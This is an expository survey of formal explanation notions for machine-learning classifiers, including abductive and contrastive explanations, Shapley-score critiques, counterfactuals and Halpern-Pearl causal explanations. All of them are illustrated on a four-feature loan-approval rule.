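# Formal representations of explanations and of the exchange between users and learned models

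## What a formal representation of an explanation has to describe

A formal representation of an explanation is a mathematical or logical object, such as a set of feature values or a formula, with an exact condition for when it explains a machine-learning model's output. Most explanations in practice are sentences, pictures with coloured regions, or lists of scores, and lack such a condition. Researchers use formal representations to prove properties of explanations and to determine how much computation it takes to find one. Some also formalise the exchange that follows, in which the recipient objects to the explanation, asks another question or corrects the model.

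That second interest belongs to the study of human-in-the-loop systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes these as systems in which people actively take part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that computer scientists apply the term both to an annotator who supplies labels when a learning program requests them and to a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation. They propose reserving it for systems that cannot produce a decision without a human's contribution. By their test, a loan officer is in the loop if she must sign every approval, but not if she can only veto decisions. Work on correcting models requires the wider sense, because a user's correction often arrives after the decision and affects only later ones.

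An early system of this kind, which the survey *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* takes as its model case, is EluciDebug, a prototype that sorts email into work and personal messages. It shows the user which words it relies on and how heavily, and the user can raise or lower those weights directly. Describing even this small exchange exactly means describing four things:

- the model, which assigns a category to every message;
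- the explanation, here the words and their weights;
- the user, meaning what she already believes about the sorting and how much detail she can follow;
- the moves, meaning what each side may send or change, and what has to happen afterwards.

Many formal accounts cover only the model and the explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of the social-science literature, provides a precedent for a broader division. It separates the explanation as a product from the cognitive process of arriving at it and the social process of communicating it.

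### A lending rule

For formal purposes, a learned model is a function. In the general form given by *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), every feature has a set of possible values, the feature space contains all combinations of those values, and the classifier assigns one class to each combination. This definition does not include how the function was trained. Much of the literature considers only Boolean functions, *f*: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, where each of *n* features is present or absent and the output is yes or no. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, defend this restriction as cleaner but still general enough for several practical cases. The restriction loses detail, however. A lender who records years of employment must choose a threshold for "long" before the analysis starts,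 and explanations of the Boolean model can then mention only whether an applicant meets that threshold.

Take a lender with four such features: *x*₁ is verified income, *x*₂ long employment, *x*₃ collateral and *x*₄ a guarantor. The lender approves exactly when

*f*(*x*) = *x*₁ ∧ (*x*₂ ∨ (*x*₃ ∧ *x*₄)) = 1,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Nobody gets a loan without verified income. With it, an applicant needs either long employment or both collateral and a guarantor. There are sixteen possible applicants, and the lender approves five of them. A real learned model would have many more features and no rule that anyone had written down, but on this one a reader can verify every claim by hand.

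An *instance* is one input with a value for every feature. The lender approves applicant A, the instance (1,1,1,1), and rejects applicant B, the instance (1,0,1,0). B has verified income and collateral but neither long employment nor a guarantor.

A *partial instance* has values for some features and leaves the others open, marked ⊥. In (1,1,⊥,⊥), only income and employment have values. A *completion* is an instance obtained by filling in every open feature. The completions of (1,1,⊥,⊥) are (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,1), (1,1,1,0) and applicant A. The completions of (1,0,1,⊥) are applicant B and the same applicant with a guarantor, whom the lender would approve. Every combination of values for the open features counts, even if no real applicant has it. For example, (1,1,0,1) would still be a completion if nobody ever brought a guarantor without also bringing collateral.

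### What a sentence or a heat map leaves unsaid

Suppose a loan officer tells applicant A, "We approved you because your income is verified." The officer could mean at least four things by this.

| What the officer might mean | Formal version | On the lending rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verified income is enough | The lender approves every completion of (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) | False: applicant B is a counterexample |
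| Nobody gets a loan without it | The lender rejects every completion of (0,⊥,⊥,⊥) | True |
| A would have failed without it | *f*(0,1,1,1) = 0 | True |
| It makes approval more likely than not | The lender approves more than half the completions of (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) | True: five of eight, if all are equally likely |

Until the officer picks a row, there is nothing to check. The claim that A's income and employment together force approval, whatever the other features are, needs no such choice: a single rejected completion of (1,1,⊥,⊥) would refute it, and there is none. (Claims of this form, pared down until no value can go, are what the literature calls abductive explanations.)

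Heat maps and highlights have the same problem, and its effects there are measurable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers in which one component selects words and a second predicts from those words alone. The highlighted words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard, since the second component receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone could attach to such a highlight, including that the words suffice for the decision, that they contain everything that informed it, and that the system picked them after deciding. They then trained a separate classifier to guess the system's decision from the pattern of highlighting, without the words themselves. For one system, it scored 69.11 on film reviews, where random guessing gives 50, and 41.4 on news topics, where random guessing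 gives 25. The pattern therefore carried information about the decision that readers would not think to look for. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the second component used the pattern. They think the problem arose because nobody had defined what information the highlight was supposed to convey.

Scores attached to features, like highlights, need a defined meaning. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, construct a case with two features in which *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂, where *Y* is the quantity to predict and *X*₂ is independent of it. The best linear model adds the two features and recovers *Y* exactly. *X*₂ is important if "important" means that it has a non-zero weight in the model's formula, but not if the word means that *X*₂ carries information about *Y*. Many popular scoring methods give such a feature a non-zero score, and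 users commonly read the score in the second sense.

The methods also disagree so much that *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) concludes that they cannot all be formalising one idea of importance. Practice varies widely too. In the 34 survey responses that *Position* (2026) reports, 24 mentions of feature scoring were spread across 16 methods.

Free-text explanations are even harder to test. When an explanation highlights words in the input, an experimenter can delete them and see whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that there is nothing comparable to delete when the explanation is free text. Restricting the form of the text can help. In one of the styles that *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) examines,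 the language model has to rewrite the input sentence so that it would label the sentence differently. The experimenters then give the rewritten sentence back to the model to check whether the label changes.

The check must also test the claim that readers take from the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method in which one network turns another model's internal state into English and a second network turns the English back into a state. Training rewards a close match between the original and reconstructed states, and on three Claude models the round trip recovers roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Šekrst and Geld object that a match shows only that the text identifies the state, since the text could do that and still be wrong about what the state does. They contrast this method with an experiment on a model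 that had to name the capital of the US state containing Dallas. Researchers hypothesised that an internal feature stood for Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the hypothesis had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer.

Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally verify that a formal definition captures what users wanted to know, and they recommend that people from several professions agree on it. Their other objection is more serious because it applies to any account that looks only at the model. For example, *f* is enough to prove that applicant B can turn the rejection into an approval by finding a guarantor. It isn't enough to show whether the guarantor makes B more likely to repay, because that depends on how the world works, and *f* contains no information about that.

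### The user and the moves

Some definitions of an explanation include its recipient. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose, but the definition doesn't describe the audience. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes the recipient in more detail. She has a model and some beliefs about the situation that fail to account for what she has observed, and an explanation is whatever, once added, lets them account for it. What B needs therefore depends on what B already knows. If B knows the lending rule and is unsure only whether the file lists a guarantor, "*x*₄ = 0" is a complete explanation, but someone who knows the file and not the rule needs to be told about the rule.

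The two sides also need a shared vocabulary. For users who communicate in a formal language and have limited capacity to reason, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) takes as a premise that user and model must agree on the meaning of every term, and that the model may combine terms only in ways the user can work through in reasonable time. If B thinks three years is long employment but the lender's threshold is five, B will think "*x*₂ = 0" is a mistake even though it is true. No formalism can guarantee that a recipient understands an explanation, and *GFGE* (2026), a framework for generating explanations, leaves whether they do to experiment.

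The moves have to be defined as carefully as the explanation. A loan officer who disagrees with B's rejection might reply "approve B", which settles the value of *f* for one applicant out of sixteen. Or she might reply "a guarantor should make no difference", which is a demand about all eight pairs of applicants who differ only in *x*₄. The lending rule violates that demand for exactly one pair, B and (1,0,1,1), but her reply doesn't specify whether the lender should approve both or reject both. A protocol, a set of rules for who may send what and how the other side must respond, has to settle such cases in advance, as well as who begins. In some of the systems that *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* covers, the program chooses which instances to ask about, while in others the user does.

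### Expressiveness and the cost of checking

The *expressiveness* of a formal language is the range of explanation notions that someone can state in it. For example, a language might let someone state that certain values force approval, but not that no smaller number of values would. Evaluating statements in a more expressive language tends to take more computation, and *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of query languages for explanations as a search for a balance between expressiveness and the computation required. A problem is *tractable* if a computer can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, for example with its square or cube.

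One way to check that (1,1,⊥,⊥) forces approval is to run the model on every completion, which takes four runs here. A partial instance with *k* open features has 2ᵏ completions. With 30 open features there are about 1.07 billion, and with 60 there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 36 years to check at a billion per second. Shorter explanations require more runs because they leave more features open. For example, an explanation that mentions three features out of sixty leaves 57 open.

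The number of completions to list grows exponentially, but a better method may exist for a particular kind of model. For example, the lending rule can be written as a decision tree that tests *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ in order, stopping as soon as the answer is settled. Only one of the tree's five end points is consistent with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1, and it is an approval, so the claim can be confirmed without listing any completions. Barceló and colleagues show that this kind of check is tractable for all decision trees but coNP-complete for neural networks with several layers.

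Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time. "Does the model reject some completion of this partial instance?" is in NP for any model that is quick to run, because one rejected completion is the proof.
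- **coNP** is the mirror image, with short proofs for "no". "Does the model approve every completion?" belongs here.
- The **polynomial hierarchy** stacks further levels on top of these by alternating "there is" and "for all". "Are there three features of A whose values force approval in every completion?" has the form of a second-level problem when the number three is part of the input.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem.

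The check may still be practical with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. To check (1,1,⊥,⊥), one uses the solver to search for values that satisfy *x*₁ ∧ *x*₂ and make *f* equal to 0. If it finds none, the claim is proved. Solvers can take exponential time in the worst case, but Arenas and colleagues note that solvers have worked well for explaining tree-based models, which are often of moderate size. They accept a polynomial number of solver calls as a reasonable target alongside polynomial time.

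Both targets concern *data complexity*, which is how the computation needed to answer one fixed query grows with the size of the model and the instance. Database theorists use the same measure, but with a database instead of a model. It suits explanations because a notion such as "these values force the prediction" is a short formula that stays the same from one applicant to the next, while the model may be very large. Because the query is fixed, a bound on data complexity doesn't limit how fast the computation grows when users ask longer questions.

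## Explanations as sets of feature values that fix or change a prediction

A *weak abductive explanation* is a set of feature values that forces the prediction, as A's income and employment together force approval. Formally, a set *S* of features gives such an explanation for a model *f* and an instance *v* if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every instance *x* that agrees with *v* on *S*. The set may include values that are not needed to force the prediction, so income, employment and collateral together also qualify, as does A's whole file.

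An *abductive explanation* is a weak one that no longer forces the prediction if any of its values is removed. Applicant A has two, {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄}. We can confirm that the second is minimal by removing each value in turn and finding an applicant who matches the remaining pair but whom the lender rejects. Without *x*₁, this is an applicant with unverified income. Without *x*₃, it is (1,0,0,1), and without *x*₄, it is applicant B. We don't need to test smaller subsets, because a set that forces the prediction still does so when values are added. If a smaller subset worked, one of these three pairs would have worked too.

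Both of A's explanations are minimal, but only {*x*₁, *x*₂} is a *minimum* abductive explanation, one with the fewest features. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set that forces the prediction a "sufficient reason", and other authors call minimal sets of this kind "prime implicant explanations".

A *contrastive explanation* instead identifies what would have to change for the prediction to change. A set *Y* is a weak contrastive explanation if some instance that agrees with *v* everywhere outside *Y* gets another prediction, and it is a contrastive explanation if, in addition, no proper subset of *Y* has that property. A has three contrastive explanations: {*x*₁}, {*x*₂, *x*₃} and {*x*₂, *x*₄}. For instance, A would still get the loan if only long employment or only collateral were missing, but not if both were. Arenas and colleagues represent the same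 explanations by the values that stay the same, so they look for the largest sets instead of the smallest.

Arenas and colleagues also define two notions whose answers are whole instances. The *minimum change required* is the nearest instance with a different prediction, where distance is the number of features that differ. The *maximum change allowed* is an instance with the same prediction such that every instance further away has a different prediction. Their last two notions apply to single features. A feature is *necessary* if it appears in every abductive explanation and *relevant* if it appears in at least one.

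| Notion | Applicant A (approved) | Applicant B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {*x*₁, *x*₂}, {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄} | {*x*₂, *x*₄} |
| Contrastive explanations | {*x*₁}, {*x*₂, *x*₃}, {*x*₂, *x*₄} | {*x*₂}, {*x*₄} |
| Minimum change required | (0,1,1,1) | (1,1,1,0) or (1,0,1,1) |
| Maximum change allowed | (1,1,0,0) | (0,1,0,1) |
| Necessary features | *x*₁ | *x*₂, *x*₄ |
| Relevant features | all four | *x*₂, *x*₄ |

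By the definition, B's income and collateral are irrelevant to the rejection because neither value helps to force it, even though both counted in B's favour. This result is the source of a long dispute about feature scores, described below.

### Each family determines the other

Two guarantees support A's approval, and overturning it means breaking both. Removing *x*₁ is enough, because both guarantees depend on it. The alternative is to remove *x*₂, which breaks the first, and either *x*₃ or *x*₄, which breaks the second. A's three contrastive explanations are therefore {*x*₁}, {*x*₂, *x*₃} and {*x*₂, *x*₄}.

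The general statement uses *hitting sets*. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with every set in the family. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

To prove this, let *S* be any set of features and *R* the remaining ones. Holding *S* fixed fails to force the prediction exactly when some completion gets a different prediction, which is also exactly when *R* is a weak contrastive explanation. So *S* is a weak abductive explanation exactly when *R* is not a weak contrastive one. *R* is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when it contains a contrastive explanation, which then shares no feature with *S*. So *S* forces the prediction exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation,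 and the minimal sets that do so are the abductive explanations. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every abductive explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem differently. They treat A's feature values, together with the statement that the lender doesn't approve A, as a set of constraints that cannot all hold. The abductive explanations are the minimal groups of values that contradict the statement, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal groups whose removal ends the contradiction. In his work on diagnosing faulty systems in the 1980s, Reiter had proved that the members of each such family are the minimal hitting sets of the other. Programs for listing both families already existed, so Ignatiev and colleagues could adapt them to list all the abductive explanations of a prediction, which they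 say nobody had done before.

This duality implies that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the duality to inputs with some features left blank.

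### Impossible applicants and preferred explanations

Suppose the lender's office records a guarantor only when there is also collateral, and the definitions now exclude applicants who can't exist. This rules out four of the sixteen combinations, including (1,0,0,1). That was the only instance that stopped {*x*₁, *x*₄} from forcing approval, so {*x*₁, *x*₄} replaces {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄} as A's second abductive explanation. It was also the only witness for {*x*₂, *x*₃}, which is therefore no longer a contrastive explanation, while {*x*₁} and {*x*₂, *x*₄} remain. The two families are still each other's minimal hitting sets, since the proof holds for any collection of instances that includes A.

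Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, credit this use of domain constraints to Gorji and Rubin (2022) and to Cooper and Amgoud (2023), and mention other work that extracts the constraints from data. A constraint makes explanations shorter, but their guarantee then depends on the constraint being true. If the office later records a guarantor without collateral, the lender may reject an applicant for whom {*x*₁, *x*₄} supposedly forced approval. This risk is greater for a constraint that a program inferred from past files than for one that follows from the office's own rules.

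Users may also care about something other than length. Suppose it takes a week to confirm A's employment and a day to confirm each of the other features. A loan officer checking the explanation would then prefer {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄}, which takes three days, to the minimum explanation {*x*₁, *x*₂}, which takes eight. A *preferred explanation* generalises both "minimal" and "minimum". The user supplies an order specifying which sets are better than others, and a preferred explanation is a set that forces the prediction when no better set does. Arenas and colleagues allow any order that their query language can define, provided that no set is better than itself and that "better than" is transitive. Two sets may be incomparable, so there can be several preferred explanations.

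### Explanations that hold with a given probability

Abductive explanations can be very long. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva computed them for small neural networks on datasets with 7 to 60 features, and found a mean length of 19.7 features and a median of 15. A single rare completion with a different prediction disqualifies a shorter set. Bassan and colleagues say that this strictness is commonly criticized and has led many researchers to move to a probabilistic definition.

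A set *S* is a *δ-sufficient reason* if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in *S* keep their values and the others vary at random. When δ = 1 and every combination of feature values is possible, *S* is a weak abductive explanation. On the lending rule, if all instances are equally likely, verified income alone gives approval with probability 5/8, and income with collateral gives 3/4. With δ = 0.6, {*x*₁} is therefore a δ-sufficient reason for A's approval. With δ = 0.7, {*x*₁} is no longer sufficient, and the minimal sufficient sets are {*x*₁, *x*₂}, {*x*₁, *x*₃} and {*x*₁, *x*₄}. With δ = 0.8, the only minimal sets are the two abductive explanations.

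The probabilities depend on the assumed distribution as well as on the model. If the twelve applicants allowed by the office's recording rule are equally likely, the probability changes from 5/8 to 2/3. The distribution of real applicants would give another figure, so the explanation's meaning is unclear unless the lender states which distribution it used.

Adding values to an explanation can also invalidate it under the probabilistic definition, but never under the strict one. With no features fixed, the lender rejects an applicant with probability 11/16, so at a threshold of 0.6 the empty set counts as an explanation of B's rejection. Fixing B's verified income lowers the probability to 3/8, so {*x*₁} does not qualify. Removing features one at a time is therefore no longer a reliable test of minimality for every model, because a set may fail while a smaller subset succeeds. The hitting-set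 argument also fails. If B's income stays fixed and the other three features vary, the rejection becomes an approval with probability 5/8, but the empty set, though an explanation, cannot hit {*x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄}.

Contrastive explanations also have a probabilistic version, which requires the prediction to change with probability at least δ when the chosen features vary. This version distinguishes between explanations that the strict definition treats alike. For example, varying A's income leads to a rejection half the time, while varying employment and collateral does so a quarter of the time.

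All of these notions explain one applicant's outcome. Bassan and colleagues also study *global* reasons, which must work for every instance at once. A global sufficient reason in the strict sense can omit a feature only if the model ignores that feature, so for the lending rule it contains all four features. Global contrastive reasons can be smaller. For example, {*x*₁, *x*₂} is one, because changing these two features can reverse any decision. Making income unverified reverses an approval, and supplying both verified income and long employment reverses a denial.

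### Shapley scores

A *Shapley score* measures a feature's average effect on the prediction. Lloyd Shapley introduced the underlying formula in game theory, and in explainability the features take the place of the players. Let φ(*S*) be the average of *f* over all instances that agree with *v* on *S*. With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

Sv(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ φ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − φ(*S*) ],

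where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*.

The formula can be read as a procedure that reveals A's features one at a time and records how much each changes the chance of approval, which is 5/16 for an unknown applicant. In the order *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, the chance rises from 5/16 to 5/8 and then to 1, where it stays, so income gets 5/16, employment gets 3/8 and the other two features get 0. A feature's score is its average change over all 24 orders. For A, the scores are 83/192, 27/192, 11/192 and 11/192, which add up to 11/16, the difference between 5/16 and 1.

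These scores are shares of a total, not probabilities of approval. The probability of approval when only income is known is 5/8, whereas income's score is 83/192 (about 0.43), and no threshold on that score would show whether income forces approval. The scores also can't show that collateral and a guarantor work only as a pair, which is plain from the abductive explanation {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄}.

Scores and relevance come apart more clearly for B:

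| Feature | Role in A's approval | A's score | Role in B's rejection | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, income | necessary | 83/192 | irrelevant | 35/192 |
| *x*₂, employment | relevant | 27/192 | necessary | −61/192 |
| *x*₃, collateral | relevant | 11/192 | irrelevant | 11/192 |
| *x*₄, guarantor | relevant | 11/192 | necessary | −45/192 |

Collateral has the same score for both applicants, although it is relevant to one outcome and irrelevant to the other.

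### Do the scores mislead?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argued that, because of such mismatches, the scores should be expected to mislead decision-makers. It listed four kinds: irrelevant features with non-zero scores, irrelevant features that outscore relevant ones, relevant features with a score of zero, and the first and third together on the same prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, then proved that such cases are not confined to tiny functions and added a fifth kind, in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

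Their construction for the first mismatch takes two rules, the second of which approves everyone the first approves and some others, and adds a feature that switches from the first rule to the second. If an instance has this feature and both rules reject it, the feature is irrelevant to the rejection but has a nonzero score. The lending rule already has this form. The lender approves on *x*₁ ∧ *x*₂ without collateral, and on the more generous *x*₁ ∧ (*x*₂ ∨ *x*₄) with it. B has collateral, and both rules reject B.

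In the fifth mismatch, which is harder to accept, an irrelevant feature gets a larger score in absolute value than the relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva take a function that outputs 1 only when *x*₄ = 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. The instance (1,1,1,1) gets 0, and the first three values alone guarantee this, so *x*₄ is irrelevant. Yet its score is 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each. In another of their examples, a feature determines which of two other features the output depends on. That feature belongs to one of the two abductive explanations of the chosen prediction, yet its score is exactly zero.

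These theorems concern exact scores, so approximating the scores better than the popular tool SHAP does would not remove the mismatches. It is less clear how often the mismatches occur, because Huang and Marques-Silva give only lower bounds on the number of affected functions and call them fairly loose. For five features, their lower bound on the number of functions that give a relevant feature a zero score is 14, out of about 4.3 billion. The first mismatch, in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, must be far more common in practice. In any rule where a feature can only help an applicant, having that feature is irrelevant to a rejection, but its score is still positive whenever the rule uses it.

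That observation also suggests a defence of the scores. B's income did raise the chance of approval, and a positive score reasonably records this. The score misleads only someone who uses it to decide what they must contest. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the method's proponents invite this reading, since an early paper stated that any feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. But "influence" can mean either an effect on the average over hypothetical applicants, which B's income has, or a part in some minimal reason for the rejection, which it lacks. The mismatches therefore show that scores can't stand in for relevance, but they don't show that scores are useless.

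Huang and Marques-Silva disclose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept the paper in 2023, and they direct readers to the public reviews. Their follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), answers several likely objections. One is that other definitions of the score exist. The paper replies that initial experiments with one alternative, which compares the instance with a fixed baseline input, suggest even worse behaviour. Another is that the examples are artificial. The paper replies with initial experiments on publicly available classifiers, which also produced misleading rankings. Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, had provided some evidence on the other side in 2020, when they reported a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and the output of SHAP.

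Other researchers have raised related doubts. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) presents Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection that irrelevant variables can get non-zero Shapley importance. They study how well a variable helps to predict an outcome across a population, so their objection supports the critics only by analogy. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) finds the interpretation of the scores as measures of importance ambiguous, which is a weaker criticism than calling it refuted.

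The critics have since proposed ways to repair the scores. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traced the problem to the formula's use of every set of features, including some that should not count. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends giving up existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most and proposes a redefinition based on logical explanations. One simple repair of this kind gives a set the value 1 if it forces the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, then applies the same formula to those values. A relevant feature now always scores above zero, and an irrelevant one always scores zero because adding it to a set never makes the set start forcing the prediction. A's scores become 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. B's become 1/2 each for employment and the guarantor, and zero for the rest. The drawback is that B can no longer see from the scores that income and collateral counted in favour of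 the application. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still calls the use of Shapley values in explainability a prime example of provable lack of rigour.

### Counterfactuals that cover more than one instance

A contrastive explanation guarantees very little. For B, the contrastive explanation {*x*₄} guarantees approval only for the instance in which B has a guarantor and everything else is unchanged. If B's collateral loses its value in the meantime, the explanation no longer guarantees approval.

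The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a stricter account of "what would have happened if", in which such a conditional is true when its conclusion holds in all the closest possible worlds where its condition holds. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva translate this into a *closest-world* explanation, which lists every nearest instance with a different prediction. For B, the explanation is "long employment or a guarantor". The list can be exponentially long for larger models.

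Their alternative is a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*, which has three parts: the features to change, a *witness* instance that gives their new values, and a *support*, the features that must keep their old values. The prediction has to change for every instance that matches on those two groups of features, whatever happens to the rest. B has two such explanations:

- With long employment and income still verified, the lender approves B whatever happens to the collateral and the guarantor.
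- With a guarantor, and with income and collateral both as they are, the lender approves B regardless of employment.

The supports distinguish the contrastive explanations {*x*₂} and {*x*₄}, which otherwise look equally good. If the collateral were lost, the new prediction would still hold after a change to *x*₂ but not after a change to *x*₄.

The minimal sets of features to change are the same as for contrastive explanations, so only the witness and the support add information. The first step in computing them finds a contrastive explanation and its witness. The second finds an abductive explanation of the model's prediction for the witness that includes all the changed features. The remaining features in that abductive explanation form the support.

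Such an abductive explanation always exists. One can build it by starting from the witness's full set of values, which forces its prediction, and removing unchanged features as long as the remaining values still force that prediction. If a smaller set inside the result also forced the prediction, it would have to omit a changed feature, because otherwise another unchanged feature could have been removed. But then restoring the omitted feature's original value would keep the new prediction, which contradicts the minimality of the contrastive explanation.

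Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets, using tree ensembles and small neural networks. Computing a conjunctive counterfactual for the trees took 2.1 seconds on average. Listing all the closest worlds reached the five-minute limit in 428 cases, and one completed list had 17,697 entries. Their explanations changed no more features than those of DiCE, a popular tool that returns a single altered instance, in 87 per cent of the tree cases and 80 per cent of the network cases. They warn against treating the comparisons as a general ranking, partly because another tool they tested minimises a different kind of distance.

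One could instead compute an abductive explanation for DiCE's altered instance. In 22.6 per cent of the tree cases, though, that explanation left out at least one of the changes DiCE had recommended, so the changes suggested to the user would not match the feature values that guarantee the prediction.

How much the guarantee covers depends on the model. For the trees, an average of 58 per cent of the features could take any value. For the networks, the average was 17 per cent, and in about a fifth of cases the guarantee covered only the witness itself. Choosing a witness further from the decision boundary raised the networks' average to 22 per cent and lowered the share of guarantees that covered only the witness to 12 per cent. The largest of these networks had 1,121 parameters.

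## Explanations defined relative to what the user knows

Both of A's abductive explanations include verified income. That part is useless to a loan officer who verified the income herself, but a definition based only on the model and the instance gives no grounds for omitting it. The definition must also include a *user model*, a formal description of what the user knows or believes.

### Telling the user something new

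*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) treats an explanation as a fact that the user doesn't know for certain and that would, if true, be a cause of what she wants explained. It describes causes with *structural equations*. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that computes its value. A *context* is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. In the lending case, the context determines the applicant's four features, and the lending rule is the equation for the decision. The equations run in one direction, so the height of a flagpole can explain the length of its shadow but not the reverse.

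The user model is the set *K* of contexts that the user considers possible. Suppose the officer knows the lending rule, A's verified income and the approval, but has not seen the rest of the file. Five of the sixteen combinations fit what she knows: (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,1), (1,1,1,0), (1,1,1,1) and (1,0,1,1). A combination of feature values explains the approval to her if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: The approval occurs in every context in *K*. She already accepts it as a fact, so this holds.
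- EX2: In every context in *K* where the values hold, they are a *sufficient cause* of the approval.
- EX3: No smaller part of the combination meets EX2.
- EX4: The values hold in some contexts in *K* and fail in others, so she learns something.

Roughly, feature values are a sufficient cause of approval if, perhaps after changes to some other features, changing these values would have led to rejection and keeping them would have led to approval. In the context where A has everything, if the collateral were removed, the lender would approve A with long employment and reject A without it. Long employment is therefore a cause, even though A also qualified another way.

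Verified income meets EX1, EX2 and EX3 but fails EX4, because the officer already knows it. Long employment meets all four conditions, and so does collateral together with a guarantor. Collateral alone fails EX2 because in (1,1,1,0) there is no guarantor and the collateral has no effect. So for this officer, the explanations true of A are the two abductive explanations with income removed.

The conditions also admit "no long employment, but collateral", which is false of A. This explanation holds only in (1,0,1,1), where the collateral is a cause. Halpern and Pearl deliberately don't require explanations to be true in their basic definition, but they note that one can add this requirement by specifying the actual context and requiring the explanation to hold there.

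They also grade explanations that fall short of EX2. The *goodness* of a partial explanation is the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. Collateral holds in three of the officer's five contexts and is a cause in two of those three, so its goodness is 2/3 if the five are equally likely. *Explanatory power* instead uses the probabilities from before the officer learned the outcome. If the eight applicants with verified income were equally likely at that point, collateral has a power of 1/2 and long employment a power of 1. This measure counts only contexts in which the fact is a cause, so a falling barometer has no power to explain rain, even though the two nearly always occur together.

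So far the officer has known the lending rule. For users who don't know the causal model, Halpern and Pearl let *K* contain pairs of a model and a context. An explanation then has two parts, a statement about how things work and a set of facts. In an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, someone who already knows that a man with lung cancer worked for years with asbestos needs only the first part. The formal definition doesn't quite allow this, because EX4 still applies to the facts. A user who knows A's whole file and lacks only the rule therefore cannot receive any explanation.

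### Later versions of the definition

Halpern later changed both the definition of cause and the conditions on explanations. Under the newer definition, other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. Long employment alone is no longer a cause of A's approval, because A's collateral and guarantor would have secured the loan without it. The minimal causes among the features are now exactly A's contrastive explanations, in which employment appears only together with collateral or a guarantor.

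Combining this newer notion of cause with EX1–EX4 gives the officer odd answers. The explanations that are true of A become "long employment and collateral" and "long employment and a guarantor", although long employment alone would have been enough. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, find similar problems in standard examples. In one, lightning starts a forest fire, and a dropped match would have needed spilled benzine to start one. Every explanation they obtain combines the lightning with an irrelevant fact about the match or the benzine. Their criticism applies to the original conditions together with the newer notion of cause. With the older notion, Halpern and Pearl get sensible explanations when either of two arsonists could have burned down a forest alone.

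Halpern's revised conditions require the values to force the outcome in every context in *K*, but the values need only overlap with a cause, not contain one. For the officer, these conditions restore "long employment" and "collateral and a guarantor" as the informative explanations. They also remove the false explanation, since an applicant with collateral but neither long employment nor a guarantor doesn't get the loan.

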